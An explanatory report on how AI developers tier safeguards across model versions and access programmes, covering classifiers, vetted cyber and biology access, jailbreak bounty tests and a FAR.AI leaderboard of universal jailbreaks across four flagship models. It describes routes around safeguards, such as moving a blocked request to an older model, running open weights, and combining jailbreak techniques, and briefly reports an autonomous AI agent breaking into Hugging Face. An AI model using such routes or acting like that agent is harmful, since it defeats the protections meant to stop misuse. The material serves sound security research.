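# Security tiers of deployed AI models: how protections differ and how weaker tiers are exploited

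## What are security tiers, and why do AI models have them?

A security tier is a version of an AI model, or a level of access to it, with its own safeguards (measures intended to prevent harmful use). AI companies rarely offer only one tier. The public gets a version with strict controls, while approved security firms or laboratories may get a less restricted one. Companies also keep selling older and cheaper models alongside the newest, and some developers publish models for anyone to download. Tiers matter for security because someone with bad intentions can choose a less protected one.

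OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how differently the tiers of one model can respond to the same request. A user asks for working attack code for a publicly known flaw in a web framework, to check that a repair holds. The public version of GPT-5.5 either flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for customers whom OpenAI has vetted writes and documents the code. The user then asks the model to run the attack against a live server. The vetted version declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, goes ahead. OpenAI said it intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 on security tasks, not much more capable.

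Open-weight models are a third case, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's controls. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and wanted help analyzing the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then analyzed the log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no outside company could block the requests.

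The comparison with OpenAI's demonstration is loose because reading a log is a different task from writing an exploit. OpenAI (2026) later found that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it was testing internally with reduced refusals. It gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, but did not report whether that tier would have accepted the log.

### The safeguards a request meets

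The first safeguard on a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, is a check on the account. Trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted, depends on this check. OpenAI, whose programme is now called Daybreak, considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved applicants get the looser safeguards only after an administrator enables access for particular staff or projects and someone turns them on for the request. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI also requires individuals using its most permissive models to have a phishing-resistant login. This requirement is sensible because someone who stole a password could otherwise gain the permissions along with the account.

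The text of the request then goes to a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a method that starts with a written list of three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly permissible but close to dangerous, and plainly fine. Anthropic generates artificial conversations of each kind, then uses them to fine-tune (further train) a finished language model. The resulting classifier blocks harmful conversations and allows permitted ones. Because it has only the text to work from, it cannot distinguish an intruder pasting in attack commands from someone pasting them in while cleaning up after the attack, a problem Hugging Face ran into.

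A request that gets past the classifiers reaches the model itself, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Removing the classifiers leaves this training in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports figures that show the size of the effect for an August 2026 release. On a set of sensitive requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing authentication, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. For vetted users in the Daybreak Blue tier, for whom OpenAI removes the classifiers, the rate was 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95%. These requests were among the most dangerous a security professional might make, so the small gap between the first two figures is weak evidence about routine defensive work. It does suggest that in the hardest cases the refusals come from the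 model itself, and that a developer who wants the work done has to train a different one.

A classifier can also read the model's answer, which catches cases where a disguised request looked innocent but the reply does not. In its 2024 plans for this layer, Anthropic described a system that updates its score as the model produces each piece of text, rather than waiting for the end.

The last stage is the review of logs, which developers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. Nobody is waiting for a reply at this stage, so the company can use slower and better classifiers. In one arrangement from the same plans, a model that is cheap to run scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The review comes too late to stop an answer, but it helps the company detect new ways of getting around the safeguards and count how often the real-time classifiers go wrong. It depends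 on stored data, which is why Anthropic generally requires customers in its programme for verified security users to let it retain theirs.

This arrangement, in which an attacker must get past several imperfect safeguards, is called defence in depth. Most of that protection is lost when someone downloads a model, because account checks, classifiers and logs all run on the developer's servers. Only the refusal training remains, and it is fragile. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

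### Jailbreaks, uplift and dual use

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole field. For biological and chemical weapons, developers fear universal jailbreaks most, because a jailbreak that works only once is of little use to someone without expertise. According to the threat model in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), such a person would need substantial guidance from the model, with dozens of queries over weeks or months.

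Universal jailbreaks are also much harder to find. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past an early set of classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Those four spent 50 hours on average, and none spent less than 33. The answers they got were usually less detailed than those of a model that never refuses, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

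A successful jailbreak gives an attacker uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other available tools already give. Measured uplift depends on which tools serve as the baseline. In its 2025 report on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measured harm relative to the tools an attacker would have had in 2023. For hacking, Anthropic proposed in 2026 to score a jailbreak against whatever tools exist at the time of the assessment. When somebody releases a comparable model with weaker protection, uplift shrinks under the 2026 proposal but not against the fixed 2023 baseline.

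The remaining term, "dual use", describes work that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, because both repairing a flaw and attacking through it start with finding it. Penetration testers, for example, break into systems as criminals do, but the organisations that own the systems hire them to do it. In Anthropic's account, the difference lies in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have, and the text of a request doesn't reliably show either.

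### Why protection is unequal

AI models differ in what they can do, and developers match each model's safeguards to its capabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), protection should be proportional to risk, with the strictest measures on the models that pose the most risk and more freedom for the rest. For example, a classifier that blocks help with weapons adds no protection to a small model that cannot provide such help.

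Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests from innocent users. These blocked requests are called false positives. Developers can let fewer dangerous requests through by also blocking similar ones that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and a wider margin produces more false positives. In an extreme case, Anthropic launched its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. Few companies would want to impose that on every model they sell.

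People disagree about how much this drawback should count. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, who took the Hugging Face incident as proof that American developers should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The narrower lesson fits the evidence better, since we can't infer from one blocked defender how many attackers the same safeguards stop. The block also looks like a mistake rather than deliberate policy. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 class log analysis and incident response as benign,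 and a block on them as a probable error.

Better classifiers would not be enough for specialists whose daily work is dual use, because their requests really are the dangerous kind. Trusted access is instead based on who is asking. Anthropic exempts some customers from certain classifiers after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has adequate security and has followed the usage policy in the past. It continues to monitor them and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on.

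Older models add further tiers, partly because customers who build products on a model need time to move, so a developer keeps several generations on sale at once. OpenAI, for example, is giving users of the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber until February 2027 to migrate. Safeguards can differ between generations, even for the same customer. A customer approved for Daybreak Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for that customer and loosens them only under the more selective Daybreak Red. This is consistent with the idea that more capable models should have stronger safeguards, but it also means the customer can take a request that the new model declines to an older one that may accept it.

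### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-documented attempt to turn these reasons into rules. It assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Each level had a deployment standard, which covered misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which covered theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). In the version in force in May 2025, the standards required the following.

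| Level | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | A usage policy and published model cards; refusal training and automated detection of misuse; checks on customers' fine-tuning; channels for reporting flaws | Defences likely to stop most opportunistic attackers |
| ASL-3 | Robustness to persistent attempts at misuse, shown through threat modelling, layered safeguards, adversarial testing, fast repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users and coverage of partners' platforms | High protection against most thieves, including organised criminals, terrorist groups and employees, but not against states that single out Anthropic |

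A model moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 deployment when it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unusually, the policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed this threshold if the company could not establish that the model was sufficiently far below it.

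Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Besides being unsure whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, Anthropic wanted the protections working before a model certainly required them, and it expected to need practice. It said that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the model did not reach the threshold. The new classifiers covered a narrow range of topics, at first only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

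Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model that Anthropic released at the same time, improved less, did not approach the threshold and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's safety policy therefore led it to sell two models of the same generation with different protections. Bengio and colleagues reported that by November 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also strengthened safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons.

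Hacking had no such threshold in 2025. Anthropic listed it as a capability to watch and mentioned tiered access as a possible response, which is roughly what developers have since built. Fixed levels now play a smaller role. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and calls for developers to present arguments that a system is safe rather than rely on fixed levels. However, Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

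The distinction between misuse and theft has outlasted the levels. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any deployment safeguards, so Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to make theft harder. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that the very large weight files take longer to steal. An attacker can exploit a weaker tier without stealing anything, by using access that a developer sells or grants, or weights that a developer has chosen to publish.

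## How do protections differ between versions from the same company?

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organisations, at the same price. Refusal training changes a model's weights, so both versions have the same refusal training. Their protections differ in the classifiers that Anthropic runs around the model.

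Anthropic had introduced this class of model in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. It hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and Fable 5 was the result. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs to give it some of Fable's abilities. When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

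The classifiers cover more than those on Anthropic's earlier models. In cybersecurity, they cover attack code and other stages of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network, because models of this class can carry out several stages by themselves. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this, although Anthropic had not trained them for it.

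Some of these classifiers still apply to Mythos users. Under the June plan, security partners would get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while selected biologists would get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. The shared refusal training also still has an effect. Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the September versions, that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which it sells to the public.

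### Four classes of cyber request

Anthropic published the rules behind Fable's cyber classifiers when the model returned from a June suspension caused by a US export control directive. The rules sort requests into four classes.

| Class | What the requests have in common | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Much more useful to attackers than to defenders, openly criminal, or extremely harmful | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
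| High-risk dual use | Part of a security professional's normal work, but meant to imitate an attack | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of industrial or payment systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | More often defensive than offensive | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
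| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Anthropic decides what belongs in the prohibited class partly by judging how much harm an activity can do. For example, it blocks hiding from security software because this is common in real attacks and the potential harm is high, even though defenders regularly practise it to check whether their own alarms work.

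Searching for a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) counts as low-risk if other widely available models can find it, and high-risk if only Fable can, because a criminal would then gain something new. The same request can therefore move to the lower class as competing models improve. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it is difficult for a classifier to apply because how hard a flaw is to find often becomes clear only after somebody has found it.

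The cyber classifiers do not cover some crimes that involve computers, including fraud, scams without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful, such as modifying games.

### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests by design. Anthropic gave it a larger safety margin than earlier Anthropic models had, and that margin includes requests that are probably fine but do not look clearly safe.

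A developer has two ways to reduce the number of harmless requests a system blocks. It can narrow the margin and accept that more dangerous requests may get through, or it can avoid that risk by training a classifier that better separates harmless requests from dangerous ones.

Anthropic described its August 2026 update to the biology classifier as an improvement of the second kind. Biology is especially difficult because legitimate research can require dangerous materials. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Someone can therefore disguise a weapons project as ordinary research.

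For the update, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier permits and blocks, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and help healthcare workers with clinical tasks, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish the detection rate.

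The company could have withheld Fable until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Starting with Fable 5.1, released in September, users could ask the model to look for vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards.

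Anthropic also presented the 60% as a fall in false positives, and it acknowledged that part of the fall came from allowing vulnerability searches, which is a change of policy. On Fable 5, Anthropic had intended to block searches for flaws that no other widely available model could find, so it now allows some requests it previously considered high-risk.

Fable 5.2 came out in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cyber requests and about 40% for biology requests. The classifiers still stop penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests instead, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

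If the two cyber reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 would block about a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before the September change. This estimate is rough because the September figure is for Claude Code sessions, while the November figure combines Claude Code with Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, another of its products. More importantly, a fall in blocks does not measure how many harmful requests get through. The evidence on that is Anthropic's statement that the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1.

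The remaining restrictions are considerable. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, described the safeguards on the company's public models as blocking "most cyber work". According to the October edition of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone could use the public models to review code for security, find flaws in their own source code and sort security alerts, but the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Yet taking malware apart to understand it is listed as benign in the four classes. The classes describe what Anthropic intends, but the safety margin can still interrupt a user whose work resembles an attack.

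Benchmark scores give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Since the models are identical, the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a much smaller difference on a test of scientific research tasks, 74.6% against 75.3%. The tests are different, so these scores do not show that the safeguards now reduce performance less.

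### How well Fable's classifiers resist attack

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Specialist firms that Anthropic hired also found none for long tasks in which the model works as an agent. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial period of access.

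The institute's progress should carry a lot of weight. The few successful participants in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge averaged 50 hours, so 1,000 hours is a serious test, but it could still miss a method that a few very skilled people would find. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop an attacker before large-scale use.

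One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable against easier attacks, sending single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner found Fable's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These results are good evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who invents a new technique or spreads an attack over a long conversation.

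Anthropic used an automated attacker to test models in long conversations. The attacker had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task, and it could go back and try again after a block. Fable resisted better than earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the system it was releasing. In a separate test without any attempt at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable from making progress on cyberattack tasks.

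Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations and automated testing from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the top level of its proposed five-level scale. This result does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

### What vetted cyber users get

Anthropic's trusted access for security work began as two programmes. Project Glasswing gave a small group access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic's earlier guide to the verification programme, approval lifted blocks only on high-risk dual-use work. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone.

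In October, Anthropic added Mythos to the verification programme and divided it into three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in its later edition, sets out what each allows:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and there is no default limit on the number of users.
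- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, exploit development and the building of offensive tools. It is for organisations whose core work, or whose internal team's core work, is attacking systems with permission. Each can have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. The limit is 25 users.

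The checks become stricter with each level. An individual seeking Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration testing firm seeking Red Team Access must provide evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks and that its staff work on devices it controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

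Anthropic may not approve even a real security company. It also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is shorter than Fable's prohibited class, which also includes malware development and hiding from security software. Anthropic presents the list as examples, so the difference does not prove that it now permits those two activities. But Red Team Access allows teams to imitate real attackers, and that work would often require them.

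Approved users can still run into refusals and mistaken blocks, and the programme leaves the biology safeguards in place.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate permission. Under the simplest arrangement, the firm's employees operate Claude, review its work and give the client only the finished result. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

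Anthropic uses a similar idea in Claude Security, its own product for finding flaws in code and suggesting fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the product would run on Mythos 5. Pogorelec reported that Claude Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the verification programme. The protection comes partly from limiting the task, because customers get the results of a Mythos scan but can't ask Mythos for anything else.

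### The life sciences programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is the biological counterpart. In June, Anthropic planned to remove its biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers. By September, it instead described a set of safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all its other safeguards still in place. Vetted biologists therefore still face some restrictions on biology and get no extra help with hacking. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to some US organisations.

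OpenAI has a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. The company considers their biosafety measures, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but some blocks remain.

### OpenAI's approach to cyber access

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak, in February 2026 and added further tiers in April and May. Anthropic makes Mythos less restricted by changing the classifiers around it, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also removes classifiers for some customers, but it has trained separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the most sensitive work.

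The two companies' results suggest they rely on different safeguards. Even without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the most sensitive requests. Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5.2, scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic. The comparison is indirect because a model may refuse a bare request for attack code yet carry out a similar step in a test exercise. If Fable does depend more on its classifiers, an attacker who gets past them gains more than one who gets past GPT-5.6 Sol's.

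OpenAI appears to have continued making separate cyber models in its GPT-6 generation. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 include a score for one called GPT-6 Cyber.

### Older models, apps and cloud resellers

A model's protections can depend as much on its age as on the customer's status. When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with its earlier public models in June, it noted that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had cyber safeguards that block requests, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. A user could have avoided these safeguards by switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.6, with some loss of capability.

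Anthropic's software sometimes pointed users towards older models. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described a block in Claude Code in April 2026. According to the error message, he could apply for the verification programme or, if he kept seeing the refusal, switch to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. This is sensible advice for a legitimate user whose request was blocked by mistake, particularly if the older model is too weak to do much harm. It also shows that Anthropic did not intend a block on one model to stop the user from trying the request on another.

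A company may not apply new protections to every customer of the same model at once. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a known distillation technique for new accounts on its API, which lets other software use the model. It exempted existing accounts until later model releases, to avoid breaking customers' software.

Choosing between a consumer app and the API mainly affects which vetted tiers are available. Anthropic offers no cyber access on its free plan and only Defense Access on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers can apply for all three levels. They can also limit access to specific staff or projects, whereas approval on a Team plan applies to every user, including those who do no security work.

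Protections also depend on which cloud company resells Claude, because Anthropic relies partly on that company's systems for monitoring. In the summer, Microsoft Foundry customers could apply to the verification programme, but customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI could not. Google's customers can now apply for every tier. Bedrock remains limited because the programme requires human review of automated safety warnings by default, and Bedrock does not yet support it. Other companies' coding tools and apps can offer Defense and Red Team Access, but not Specialized Access.

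### Is a cheaper model always less safe?

A more expensive Claude model does not necessarily have stronger protections. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same but had very different safeguards. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, cost more than twice as much as either. Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Sonnet 5.5, from its cheaper line, in the same terms as those on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. But Opus 4.6, from a more capable line, had no blocking cyber safeguards in June.

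For these models, release date and intended customer indicate the strength of protections better than price does, but directly measuring how well a particular version resists misuse requires testing it. A model can also be called "less safe" because it would cause more harm if its safeguards failed. A well-protected model could do far more damage after a successful bypass than a small model that is easy to jailbreak but gives an attacker little help.

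The table compares the main tiers at the two companies.

| Tier | Who gets it | What is lifted | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The general public | Nothing, though it blocks fewer requests than 5.1 | Blocks on penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research; measures against distillation |
| Claude, Defense Access | Vetted individuals and organisations | Blocks on defensive work such as malware analysis and checking flaws | Blocks on offensive work; biology safeguards |
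| Claude, Red Team Access | Vetted organisations that test security by attacking | Blocks on authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Limits on testing critical infrastructure; bans that apply at every level; biology safeguards |
| Claude, Specialized Access | Organisations reviewed with the US government | Blocks on authorised attacks against critical systems | Bans that apply at every level; biology safeguards |
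| Claude, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Some blocks on professional biology research | Safeguards adapted to research; cyber safeguards |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | The need for individual vetting to benefit from Mythos 5.2 | Limits on what the product can do |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusal training; standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
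| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | A more selective group of defenders | Some safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra | Checks on identity and intended use |
| OpenAI, life sciences access | Selected institutions with service agreements | Limits on detail in dual-use answers | Some blocks |

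## How much do safeguards vary between companies and open models?

If one company's model refuses a request, the user can try another company's model. In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much an attacker could gain by doing this. The researchers ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four developers and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

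### How FAR.AI tested the models

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text. The team adapted the techniques instead of copying prompts word for word, because developers tend to block exact prompts once they circulate. Attackers usually combine several techniques, and this collection allows more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tried 1,500, of which a program chose 1,000 at random and one experienced tester assembled 500 by hand.

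FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and the rest were less technical but plainly harmful. The team had trouble similar to Hugging Face's when preparing the requests, because closed models frequently refused even to rate them. It used open-weight models for the ratings instead.

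A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. An attempt succeeded if the model gave a relevant answer with specific, usable content. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team began with eight requests per field and continued only with combinations that succeeded on at least half of them.

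FAR.AI then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in two ways. The simpler estimate divides the money the team spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and the first is harder to find when ten jailbreaks are variations on a single idea than when they are unrelated. The second estimate therefore models an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, checks the promising ones thoroughly and stops at the first that works. It also corrects for near-duplicates.

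### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spend per jailbreak found at random | Modelled cost of finding one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; over $14,200 in biology |
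| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |

Experience helped the attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly did best in the same fields where random search did well, which suggests that skill made attacks on existing weak points more reliable but did not uncover new ones.

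Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the team repeated each of the 360 requests up to ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI described the gap in jailbreaking costs between models as more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000, but this compares an average spend with a modelled minimum. In modelled costs alone, and excluding biology, a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as one for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied the assumptions of its cost model. The dollar amounts assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better evidence of relative difficulty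 than of what a real attacker would pay.

The announcement also gave a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field. The figure for a single field can be lower than the overall average of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several fields counts once in each field but only once overall.

### Why biology was different

FAR.AI lists no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, although its announcement said the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every field. That may be true of individual answers, but Grok 4.5 did not meet the 75% threshold in biology.

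One likely reason is that all four companies screen biology requests heavily. FAR.AI sent each company's system requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often it blocked them before the model began to answer. Every company blocked at least 80% of the biology requests. Anthropic blocked all of the cyber requests and OpenAI blocked about 88%. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI blocked none, and their models had universal jailbreaks for cyber requests.

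Early blocking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI stopped only about 1% of chemistry requests this way, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry. Its protection there must come from a later safeguard, such as refusal training or a check on the answer. This fits the earlier finding that the model refuses almost all of the most sensitive cyber requests even without its classifiers.

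The biology result is also less certain than the others because of how FAR.AI graded the answers. It used an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the model's grades against 600 responses that staff had labelled by hand. The model counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. At that biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fall below the threshold. However, the biology rate comes from only 60 responses, and the same grader did find universal jailbreaks in biology for an older version of Grok.

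Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros at Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand-labelled set included 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two companies. After a second review, staff found no successful jailbreaks in those responses.

### Why "none found" gives only a lower bound

A test can fail to find a jailbreak that exists. Suppose three in every 1,000 combinations would work against a model. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so finding none does not rule out a success rate of up to roughly 0.3%. FAR.AI used this kind of reasoning to calculate its figure of $14,200, which is what the search would cost if the success rate were as high as the results plausibly allow. The search would cost more if the true rate were lower, and it would never succeed if no combination worked.

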